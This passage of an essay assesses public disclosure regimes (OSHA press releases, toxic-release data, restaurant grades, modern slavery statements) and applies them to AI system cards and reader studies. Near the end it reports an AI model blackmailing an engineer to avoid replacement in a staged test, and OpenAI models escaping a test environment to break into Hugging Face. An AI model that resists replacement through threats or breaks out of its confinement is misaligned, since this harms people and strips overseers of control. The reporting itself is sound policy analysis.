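In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces safety rules in most other American industries, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases described the violations in detail and went to local newspapers and trade magazines. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1 per cent of workplaces in a year, and only about 1 per cent of inspections lead to penalties that large.

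Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cut-off to measure the effect. A workplace fined $41,000 is usually much like one fined $39,000, but is far more likely to appear in the local paper. OSHA had not announced the cut-off, so employers could not easily deliberately keep their fines below it. Johnson looked at later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km, whose managers were likely to have seen the story.

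Regional offices did not follow the rule consistently, and crossing the cut-off raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Neighbours of workplaces just above the cut-off had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection than neighbours of those just below. If this difference came entirely from the extra press releases, each release led to 0.40 ÷ 0.24, or about 1.7, fewer violations per inspection, a fall of 73 per cent from the average of 2.3. But the standard error in Johnson's online appendix is consistent with anything from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations. The effect was smaller over a wider area, at about 0.7 fewer violations within 50 km.

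Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The number is high because an inspection mainly affects the workplace inspected, while a newspaper story can reach hundreds of workplaces. It also depends heavily on assumptions, and a draft of the same paper, Johnson (2017), conservatively put it at "at least 40". Both versions show that publicity was an efficient way for OSHA to improve compliance, but not that it could replace inspections, because OSHA needs inspections to find the violations it publicises.

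Employers had reason to worry about publicity. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, recounts that Starbucks dropped a flavouring supplier a week after OSHA publicised its violations. Company lawyers had also told a former head of OSHA that their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

But customers probably do not explain most of the effect. Johnson divided the workplaces by union strength in their county. Within 10 km, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations where unions were strong and had no effect where they were weak. Dividing them by whether state law restricts unions gave almost the same result. Workers who read that a nearby factory is dangerous can demand changes at their own, but only if they have the power to win them. Counties with strong unions differ from others in many ways, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison at the cut-off.

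Violations of kinds that the press release didn't describe fell by just as much as those it did. This suggests that employers weren't just reading the stories to learn which rules OSHA was enforcing, because they would then have fixed mainly the kinds of fault described. In Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming*, the critic Edwin Foulke questions whether the improvement lasts, but Johnson still found fewer violations in the third year after the penalty.

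This kind of publicity depends on an agency choosing to provide it. OSHA stopped announcing enforcement cases against construction companies in the first months of Donald Trump's presidency in 2017, according to the trade magazine ENR. OSHA's *News Releases* shows that the agency was again naming employers in 2026. However, its inspections fell from 29,229 between April and September 2024 to 23,531 in the same months of 2025, according to figures that Senator Elizabeth Warren published and the safety magazine ISHN reported.

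### Toxic releases that firms report themselves

In both cases, a government inspector found the violations. AI developers write their own system cards, so the Toxics Release Inventory is a closer comparison. It is a public database in which American factories report how much of each listed chemical they release. Congress created it in 1986, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first figures in June 1989.

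Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied how journalists and investors responded to companies' pollution figures. The higher a company's figures, for example for air emissions or waste shipped elsewhere, the more likely newspapers were to write about its pollution. Share prices of the reporting companies fell by more than the general market would predict, and the average company lost $4.1 million in value on the day of publication. Unlike the mine citations, these figures were new to the public. Since all the companies' figures came out together, other news about polluting industries that day could have affected the share price result, but not the finding about newspapers. The newspaper finding suggests that reporters can find the worst offenders in a huge set of data if each firm's record is a single number they can rank.

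It is harder to establish whether the Inventory reduced pollution. The EPA reported that releases fell by about 43 per cent in the first eleven years, and many people credited publicity. But nobody had recorded these releases before the Inventory began, so researchers cannot tell whether they were already falling. Factories also reported their own figures, often from estimates, and could lower them by changing how they estimated. Other regulations may have contributed too, since a refinery that installs equipment to meet an ordinary air-pollution limit may also release fewer toxic chemicals. For this reason, *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* used differences in regulation between states to test whether the Inventory caused the decline at refineries.

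*Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012) examined 25,523 factories and found that the press covered a factory's toxic emissions more when more newspapers operated nearby. A dangerous factory in an area without newspapers could therefore escape attention even though its figures were in the same national database as the others.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in 1998. Inspectors had scored kitchens before, but customers rarely saw the results. A 2003 study of the change by the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie became perhaps the most cited success story for disclosure. They found that inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent. A restaurant's revenue had not depended on its score before the change, but afterwards an A grade raised revenue by about 5 per cent. They also found that hospital admissions for foodborne illnesses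 fell by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the last result with more data. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California in the years before the grades, so admissions in Los Angeles were unusually high and would have fallen anyway once the outbreak ended. Admissions also dropped sharply in 1998 in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those counties, they found the same apparent effect.

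They also objected that the original study left out the most common foodborne infection after salmonella and covered only a few years. A small number of outbreaks cause most admissions, so one bad year can easily look like the effect of a policy. Better methods avoid this mistake but cannot reliably detect even a fairly large benefit. The reanalysis therefore shows that nobody knows whether the grades prevented illness.

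In a reply the same year, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their original conclusion but conceded that the fall in Los Angeles was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. That comparison matters most because those counties had been through the same outbreak. The grades could still have worked if they also prompted restaurants in neighbouring counties to clean up, as a chain with branches on both sides of the border might, but then no local comparison could measure the benefit.

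The higher scores are not entirely reliable evidence either. An inspector may overlook a dirty shelf to keep a restaurant from losing its A. The Transparency Policy Project cites research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. In the mining study, injuries fell along with citations, so lenient inspectors are less likely to explain the result. The restaurant evidence has no similar check while the hospital figures are in dispute.

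Evidence that customers respond is stronger. In San Francisco, the review website Yelp began to show the city's hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, this reduced signs of intent to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to others. Yelp then used the same scores to add a prominent alert to the worst restaurants' pages, and signs of intent to buy from them fell by a further 9 per cent. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to receive a second one. As with the mines, the information was already public, and showing it where people were making a decision changed the behaviour of both customers and restaurants.

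### Modern slavery statements

The United Kingdom's Modern Slavery Act 2015 shows how weak a disclosure requirement can be without any of these mechanisms. Companies that do business in the UK and have a turnover of at least £36 million must publish an annual statement on what they have done to keep forced labour out of their operations and supply chains. A director must sign the statement, and the company must link to it from a prominent place on its homepage. The Act suggests six topics but requires none of them, and a company can comply by stating that it took no steps.

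No official routinely checks the statements. The government can ask a court to order a company to publish one, but the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaign group, found in 2021 that the government had not obtained any orders in the first five years. An independent review for the government in 2019 estimated that about 40 per cent of the companies covered were not complying. In 2022 the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's accounting regulator, examined 100 large companies and found that about one in ten had no statement, and that only a third of the statements were clear and easy to read.

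Researchers have studied the wording of these statements much more than who reads them. For years, outsiders could not get a complete list of the companies that should have published one. The government opened a central register in 2021 but did not require companies to use it. Most of the documented readers are charities and academics who score the statements, and they have no direct power over a company that scores badly.

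In 2020, the investment manager Rathbones and other investors wrote to 22 large listed companies that had not met the Act's requirements, and threatened to vote against approving their annual accounts. Nearly all the companies complied within the year. This shows that a few readers with votes can enforce a weak law, but the law requires only a document, which a company can produce without learning anything about conditions at its suppliers.

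### Four conditions, applied to AI

The clearest successes, the mines and the press releases, have four things in common. Someone could count the harm or the violations that lead to it. The figures meant the same thing for every firm and were backed by an inspector. They also reached people who could punish the firm for a bad record.

| Disclosure | What it counts | Comparable between firms? | Who checks | Who can punish | What changed |
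|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine citations | Violations, fines, deaths | Yes | Government inspectors | Investors | Fewer citations and injuries |
| OSHA press releases | Violations, fines | Yes | Government inspectors | Workers, business customers | Fewer violations nearby where unions are strong |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Quantities of chemicals | Roughly | Mostly the firm | Investors, neighbours | Reported releases fell, cause uncertain |
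| Restaurant grades | Hygiene score | Yes, if inspectors are consistent | Local inspectors | Diners | Higher scores, effect on illness disputed |
| Modern slavery statements | Nothing in particular | No | Nobody routinely | A few investors | More statements, little evidence on forced labour |
| AI system cards | Test results | Rarely | Mostly the developer | Depends on the reader | Not yet measured |

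Five cases can't prove that all four conditions are necessary. Countable harm may be on the list partly because researchers can only demonstrate a success where there is something to count. Modern slavery statements might have improved some workers' lives without the improvement showing up in the data.

AI safety reports do worst on countable harm, at least for the catastrophic risks that the American state laws address. Suppose a careless developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.1 per cent chance. After ten years, the careless developer would still have a 90 per cent chance of a clean record and the careful one 99 per cent, so outsiders could not tell them apart by counting catastrophes. Mine regulators have a similar problem with explosions, so they count the violations that make explosions more likely. The nearest equivalent for AI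 would be a public count of smaller failures, such as attackers getting past safeguards or a model acting outside its instructions. The incident reports that the state laws require cannot serve this purpose, because they are not public.

Test results could substitute for injury rates if they were comparable across developers. Injuries per 200,000 hours mean the same at a small quarry as at a large coal mine, but an AI developer can report a lower failure rate than its rival because it asked easier questions. The mine study also needed thousands of mines to detect a 13 per cent improvement. There are so few frontier developers that a similar study could not detect an improvement of that size from SB 53.

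MSHA must inspect every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times. No American state sends inspectors to test frontier models, and the Illinois audits will mainly cover compliance. System cards are therefore more like the Toxics Release Inventory than the mine records. If results improve from one card to the next, readers will have the same difficulty telling whether the risk fell or only the reported figure did. Outside evaluators reduce this problem when they run their own tests and control what they publish, but they help less if the developer chooses the tests and approves the text.

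Some people can punish AI developers, but they won't necessarily do so over the risks in question. The miners and factory workers in these studies were protecting themselves, as are diners who avoid a dirty restaurant. Skilled AI researchers have plenty of bargaining power, since they can leave for a competitor, but they are not in much more danger from a model than anyone else, and they often know more about it than they could learn from its card. The catastrophic risks of AI also fall largely on people who are not the developer's customers.

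Investors are a more promising audience, because they punished mine owners for risks that fell on other people. A legislature could copy the mining rule and make publicly traded developers report safety incidents in their SEC filings. Companies can usually omit facts too minor to affect an investor's decision, and a very large company could say that about almost any single test result. Congress allowed no such exception for mines, so Berkshire Hathaway had to list every serious citation at a clay pit in Arkansas. But a similar rule for AI would miss developers that do not file with the SEC, just as the mining rule missed most private mines.

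## What officials, buyers and the public say about AI documentation

Records of injuries and violations can show that firms changed after publicity, but not whether many people read the disclosures or what those readers thought. To learn that, researchers have to ask people, and two teams have done so for AI documents. One interviewed city officials and the companies that sell AI to them, and the other interviewed lawyers and campaigners who try to influence AI policy. Pollsters have also asked Americans many questions about AI, but hardly any about its documentation.

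### A questionnaire for companies that sell AI to cities

American cities buy most of their AI systems from private companies and often know little about how those systems work. In 2023, state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition to share tools for managing AI, including the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 questions about a product's purpose, training data, test results and oversight. The Coalition keeps a searchable register of completed sheets, and vendors generally have to fill one in before they can join. More than 600 public bodies are now members.

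Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, analysed 39 sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025 and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. The products were modest compared with a frontier model, and included chatbots that answer residents' questions and software that helps to review permits. But the sheets have an advantage over most system cards, because officials can see them while deciding whether to buy and can put follow-up questions to a vendor who wants the contract. Fung, Graham and Weil would expect disclosure to work best when the buyer is making that decision.

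The answers were still poor. Two of the researchers scored them on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, where 16 of the 39 got full marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One vendor said little more than that its model had learned from "tens of thousands of images". On testing, 21 or 22 got the lowest score (the paper gives both figures), and 18 of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy without giving a result. Many vendors left the box for their responsible AI policies empty, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was in progress.

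Vendors who did report results rarely described the test. One claimed 90 per cent accuracy in internal testing without saying how many questions it used or how hard they were. None used a public dataset, so officials could not properly compare two chatbots even if both vendors gave a percentage. Another vendor, asked about performance, reported that its product cut the time for writing reports by 70 to 90 per cent, which would interest a busy department, but the department would also need to know how often the reports were wrong.

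A structured form made academics' statements about their own use of AI more complete. The FactSheet suggests that fixed questions help less when the people answering are selling something, at least if the answers are free text. Vendors would have less freedom in how they answer if the form specified the test and required the score.

More than half of the vendors gave no test result, which conflicts with the theory of unravelling. Under that theory, firms disclose because others assume that a silent firm is hiding bad results. Either officials do not penalise omissions, or vendors have stronger reasons to withhold results. The interviews support both explanations.

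### Why vendors held back, and what officials did with the sheets

Many vendors feared that competitors would learn their methods, which one executive called "our edge". American public-records laws let people request documents from a government, so what a vendor tells one city may reach the whole industry. Small companies without much legal help were especially worried. Some vendors still saw a benefit in openness. One thought that sharing more with governments led to better opportunities, but warned that anything a company wrote on the form could reach a rival.

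Other vendors could not answer because many products run on a model from a developer such as OpenAI, and the vendor doesn't know what data the developer used. Several people suggested adding standard options to the form for the most common models. System cards would be a good source for these options. Somebody could copy the relevant facts from a developer's card once, and every city that bought a product built on that model would benefit without opening the card. This would work only for facts the developer had published.

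Some officials did not want the missing details. A finance specialist in a small city said that the technical side did not matter to her office, only whether the product solved the problem. Others cared a lot about training data, or about whether a vendor would keep training its model on the city's data. But officials and vendors doubted that agencies had the expertise to interpret a very detailed answer. Agencies often relied on certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO standards instead, much as investment funds rely on the proxy adviser ISS. These certifications cover a company's general practices, and no comparable one shows whether a model is biased or suits a particular job.

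The researchers wanted to know how the sheets influenced agencies' dealings with vendors, but they report no purchase that a sheet stopped, changed or secured, even though conditions for disclosure were unusually good. They may have missed some, since they set out to learn what people wanted from the sheets and did not follow contracts from start to finish.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the sheet works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. If a vendor writes vaguely that people review its system's output for bias, an official can ask who reviews it and how. One city privacy specialist described a vendor that willingly gave an imperfect answer because it trusted the city not to use the answer against it. For judging quality, the researchers recommend audits, pilot projects and tests that agencies run themselves. They also advise the Coalition, which has considered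 awarding vendors a badge, against certifying products based on their sheets alone.

The advice is sensible, but the evidence that conversations help is weaker than the evidence that the documents omit information. The researchers could count the blanks in 39 documents. For the benefits of dialogue, they rely on what a few participants told them and on questions that officials could ask, though many may never ask them. The advice also applies poorly to system cards. A city can refuse to sign a contract until the vendor answers, and a regulator or a very large customer may have similar leverage over an AI developer, but someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot has none.

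### Lawyers and campaigners reading real cards

For an earlier study, *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 people between July and October 2023. The participants monitored the industry for a living and had experience of AI policy; 13 came from civil-society groups and six from law or regulation. Each participant first described the questions that an ideal document would answer. They then picked a type of document from a list of formats created by Google, Microsoft and Meta, and thought aloud while reading a completed, published example. The examples covered products such as face detection and the ranking of posts on Instagram.

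The researchers sorted the participants' concerns into four barriers:

- The documents treat the people whom AI affects as a secondary audience.
- Companies show off documents for their more admirable models.
- People rely too heavily on transparency to bring about change.
- The documents shift responsibility for safe use from the company to the user.

The card for face detection shows that different audiences have different concerns. It reported the software's accuracy, and one participant was glad that it dealt with some known harms. But she said the community groups she had talked to worried about surveillance, and that for them "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better". Another participant complained that such cards describe the model but leave out its uses, where the harm happens.

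The complaint that companies document only their admirable models is now partly out of date. SB 53 requires a transparency report for every new frontier model that a developer deploys, and cards such as the one for Claude Opus 4 contain embarrassing results. But participants particularly wanted documents for unfinished models, while there was still time to change the models, and the law does not give outsiders those documents. Companies can also be selective within a document. A participant who read Meta's card for the Instagram feed noticed that it gave only some of the ranking rules and suspected that the company had picked harmless ones.

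Participants said that publishing information about a harm does not by itself reduce it. One researcher at a civil-society group thought that campaigners and policymakers ask for transparency because it annoys the fewest people and requires the least of companies. Ben-Shahar and Schneider explain the popularity of disclosure laws in almost the same way, but the researcher's view is somewhat weightier because it comes from inside the movement that campaigns for such laws.

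Participants also feared that documents could make matters worse. The same researcher admitted to caring less about a harm once it was documented. Another thought that a thin document let companies satisfy a formality and release powerful products sooner. An attorney who read Microsoft's note on sentiment analysis, software that judges whether a text is positive or negative, thought the limitations were too serious for listing them to be enough. These are opinions, and nobody in the study could name a product released earlier because it had a card, but they are still a useful warning against counting published documents as progress.

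Several participants reacted badly to Microsoft's notes because the opening text stressed the customer's choices, and they had expected Microsoft to explain its own. Participants pointed out that admitting to a known harm may create legal liability. That risk gives a company's lawyers good reason to prefer stressing the customer's choices, and it discourages frankness in the sections that matter most to outsiders.

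Kawakami and colleagues worked for Microsoft at the time, and some people they contacted refused to join a study funded by a technology company. The researchers therefore suspect that their participants were friendlier to the industry than others in the field, which would make the participants' criticism more striking. But people who campaign on AI for a living are probably more critical of technology companies than the average official or customer.

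Interviews like these are good at uncovering reasons and obstacles that test scores would miss, such as vendors holding back because of public-records laws. But neither study can show how common it is to read AI documentation, because both recruited people who were already engaged with the subject. The FactSheet researchers found participants largely through the Coalition, while the earlier team approached people who worked on AI policy, who then recommended others. An official who had never heard of a model card was unlikely to be included in either study. The most one can infer is that if these participants find the documents hard to use, less engaged people will probably find them at least as hard.

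### What pollsters have asked

Measuring how many people read the documents would require a survey of a broad sample. No known survey from 2025 or 2026 asked the public, business buyers or legislators' staff whether they had read, or even heard of, a system card or a frontier AI framework. One may exist, especially among the many surveys that consultancies run for business customers.

Pollsters have asked people whether they approve of disclosure, and most do. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June 2026 survey of 1,690 American adults, found that 89 per cent supported making AI companies publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems. The same share supported independent review before release. The published answers on disclosure include no "not sure" category, which probably raised the figure. Verasight did offer a similar option when it asked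 whether respondents trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, and 56 per cent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

The 89 per cent figure does not predict how many people will read the documents. Supporters who never open a card are not hypocrites, because they can reasonably want the documents to exist while expecting journalists and experts to read them. Free riding predicts this combination of wide support and little use.

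A similar gap appears in Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), an August 2026 poll of 1,000 adults. In it, 72 per cent supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully. Support was 78 per cent among people who use AI every day. These supporters were evidently still using AI, though one person giving it up would have achieved nothing. The sample came from an online panel and was not random, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

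Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* (2025) found that 82 per cent of the public had seen, read or heard something about AI in the past year, up from 77 per cent in 2024. But people can hear about AI without knowing that its developers publish safety reports. Caltech (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters which of ten technology and AI companies they had heard of, but did not ask about those companies' documents.

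Honest answers would be harder to get, but a pollster could estimate how many people falsely claim to have read a system card by listing one for a model that doesn't exist alongside several real ones. If 6 per cent claimed to have read a real card and 5 per cent claimed to have read the invented one, the real card's true readership would be close to 1 per cent.

The evidence on whether business buyers read AI documentation is only indirect. Just Capital reviewed what 1,002 large American companies disclose about AI. About 26 per cent disclosed that their board oversees it, and 7 per cent disclosed having a senior executive responsible for managing it. Companies without such an executive may have nobody whose job includes reading a supplier's system card, though a company can easily give someone that job without announcing it.

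Downloads are some evidence of which free models users choose. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face whose weights anyone can copy. Nearly all had a model card, and about three quarters of the cards had some content specifically on safety. The researchers counted terms related to safety and governance in each card and compared the count with the model's downloads. Downloads explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in these counts. The amount of safety documentation depended much more on which company had made the model.

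If many users had been choosing models for their safety documentation, the better-documented ones should have been more popular. The test is crude, though, because a long list of safety terms may contain no useful information, and all 500 models were already very popular, so the comparison leaves out any that users had rejected. The result seems to conflict with the experiment in which adding cards was associated with more downloads, but those cards may have attracted users for reasons other than safety.

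### Plain-language cards for legislators

Legislators' staff are a small but influential audience. Surveys have also asked them and legislators about AI, but not about what they had read before forming a view on regulation. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57 per cent of congressional aides wanted a combination of federal and state rules for AI. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that most of the 40 state legislators who answered a poll used AI in their own work.

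Some people in the field assume that the existing documents are too technical for this audience. Brooks, Huang and Mace, in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, propose a separate, shorter card for policymakers. It would have at least six parts:

- the purpose of the model
- the source of its data
- its performance before and after release
- its known limitations, risks and biases
- its likely effects on society
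- how it compares with similar models from other countries.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would design a template and publicly recognise companies that used it well. Each federal agency could adapt the template and decide whether to require a card from its suppliers.

As an example, they rewrote part of Meta's card for its Llama 3.1 model. Meta had called it an "auto-regressive language model that uses an optimized transformer architecture". They wrote instead that the model uses mathematical functions to predict relationships between pieces of text. This is easier to read, but a legislator deciding how to vote on a safety bill would learn little from either version. The rewritten passage explains how the model works and what data it learned from, but not whether it could help someone build a weapon.

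Brooks and colleagues also give an example of a warning that was easy to understand but left out a test result, a problem plainer language would not have fixed. A large public dataset of images, used to train popular AI models, turned out to contain images of child sexual abuse. The card for one such model warned users about disturbing content and mentioned a filter that reduced it, but did not say that in a check of 3,000 items, the filter had correctly tagged only four of the twelve harmful ones.

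Nobody has tested whether policymakers would read these policy cards or decide anything differently because of them. The email-writing experiment with compact impact cards is encouraging about the format, but the FactSheet gives reason to doubt what companies would write in them. Companies would fill in the policy cards voluntarily, in their own words and partly to win recognition. Under similar conditions, most vendors gave cities marketing material and left out the test results.

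Somebody else could write the summary instead. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports in 23 years and made summaries available to every member. Congress abolished it in the 1990s, and Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes lobbyists, companies and outside groups filling the gap it left. A revived office, which would have no product to sell, could read each system card once on behalf of all 535 members, much as ISS reads company filings for funds.

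Staff may already be getting summaries from chatbots. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in which 27 per cent said AI informed their views on a topic, up from 17 per cent a year earlier. Many used it for background research. A chatbot can condense a 120-page card in seconds, which saves most of the reading. But if an aide asks a chatbot about its own developer's safety record, the summary comes from a product of the company under scrutiny, and the aide would have to open the card to check it.

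## How journalists and watchdog groups have used AI safety reports

Journalists and watchdog groups publish what they find, so outsiders can trace who read a few of the disclosures and what happened next. An aide who asks a chatbot about a system card, by contrast, leaves no public record.

### The blackmail test

In one test described in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company. The testers gave it emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it with another AI system and was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer dropped the plan, and did so in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Claude's values.

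Anthropic explained in the same passage that, to get this result, the testers had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had other options, it strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to managers.

Reporters found the passage almost immediately. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes the headline "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed" and notes that a speaker in Congress mentioned the finding. It adds that most coverage failed to stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly. The headline is accurate, but it leaves out the affair, the instruction about goals and the lack of alternatives. Someone who read only the headline could think that any user who threatened to switch models risked blackmail.

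The missing context made the finding easier to dismiss. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that it was easy to steer a model into producing "a headline-grabbing result". Researchers who run such tests replied that extreme scenarios show what a model can do. Both points are fair, because the test shows that the model will blackmail someone in some circumstances but gives very little evidence of how often those circumstances arise.

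The headlines are not known to have changed Anthropic's conduct. A month after the card, the company ran similar staged tests on 16 models from several developers and found that its competitors' models also resorted to blackmail. It may have planned that study before the coverage. The May headlines were only about Claude because Anthropic was the company that had published the test.

### Google's late card

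Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, labelled it experimental and published no model card with it. Technology reporters pointed out the missing card in early April. Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release, and critics complained that it contained little about dangerous abilities.

Outsiders could notice Google's delay in publishing safety evaluations without technical skill, by checking the dates against what the company had promised. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers had promised governments that they would be open about how they assess the risks of their most advanced models. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of such models, wrote an open letter accusing Google of breaking these commitments, and 60 British parliamentarians signed it in August 2025. The signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed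 once the public could use it, and to set a timetable for publishing safety evaluations. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

The letter's effect, if any, is hard to determine. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card in February 2026, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. But SB 53 had taken effect by then, so the law could explain the card just as well.

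Writing for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, Gallagher describes a second gap at Google that was much harder to spot. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. It scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked for them, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had run additional evaluations and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

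Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on this model, which would mean that the public used it for a week while Google pointed to the previous model's results. This is plausible but unproven, since giving a model more time to reason can also raise its score. Anyone could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no card, but to question the Deep Think release, somebody had to remember a clause in the framework, connect it with a test score and write to the company.

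### OpenAI's "ambiguous" wording

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) described it as the first launch the company was treating as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out, so it was "activating the associated safeguards". Fortune (2026) reported the rating the same day, along with a post about it by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

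The rating comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in which the company promises not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. The framework covers misuse safeguards, which stop customers from using a model for attacks, and misalignment safeguards, which protect against the model itself, for instance if it deceived OpenAI's staff or sabotaged their research while they were using it. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who rated AI developers on safety, interpreted the rules to mean that a High rating in cybersecurity triggers both kinds, with misalignment safeguards applying to large-scale use inside the company.

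Near the end of the card, on page 29 by Gallagher's count, OpenAI read the framework more narrowly. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, but acknowledged that it lacked a robust way to measure it and relied on substitute tests. It already monitored its own staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate if the safeguards were required.

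The Midas Project noticed this passage within days and accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which makes large developers follow their own frameworks. On 10 February, Nolan (2026) reported the group's argument that the safeguards should have been in place before the launch, in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The group also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped global rankings for completing tasks by itself. If the rules were unclear, the group said, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

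OpenAI answered that it was "confident" it had complied with the law. It said its substitute tests had shown no long-range autonomy and its internal experts agreed. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and saw no ambiguity in them.

OpenAI's explanation was convenient, because the company discovered the ambiguity just as the stricter reading would have applied to a product it wanted to sell. But it has some independent support. Stein-Perlman had written "probably" after the misalignment safeguards in his summary well before the dispute over this model began. His doubt may have had nothing to do with autonomy, but even a critical and very attentive reader had not found the rule completely clear.

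OpenAI promised clearer wording in future versions of the framework. Fortune moved OpenAI's denial higher in its story and rewrote the headline to make clear that the company disputed the claim. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex is publicly known.

The argument resumed in July, when OpenAI models that had reportedly operated independently for days escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*). The attack is poor evidence of how autonomous GPT-5.3-Codex was in February, because the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system.

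After the break-in, outside experts also went back to the framework's definition of "Critical", the level above High. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. Several experts thought the attack met the definition. Johnston agreed that it did on a plain reading, but pointed out that the definition mentions previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and the models may not have exploited the most serious kind.

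California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November 2026. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) gives similar grounds and mentions neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex. The February complaint may have made officials more attentive to OpenAI, but no public evidence connects the complaint to the lawsuit.

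### The GPT-6 Astra card

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy SB 53. It sets out risk tiers for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI committed to assessing every new model for each danger and giving it a tier from one to three.

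The Midas Project looked for these tiers in the cards for the June preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It found none and accused OpenAI of three violations. Fortune published the story on 14 September, and the Romanian news site Capital retold it, crediting Fortune, in *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. Many of those who heard about the missing tiers therefore did so because a small nonprofit had spent a few hours on the work.

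OpenAI had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework instead. That assessment produced the best-known finding about Astra, that it was "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it could carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself. The Midas Project objected that the older framework does not assess loss of control, which the July attack had made the danger people most wanted to know about. OpenAI replied that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices matched the regulations.

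Anyone can confirm that the cards contain no tiers, but only someone with the power to demand internal records could find out whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately or never assigned them. The difference could matter legally, since leaving out assigned tiers would be a failure to report, while never assigning them would be a failure to follow the framework.

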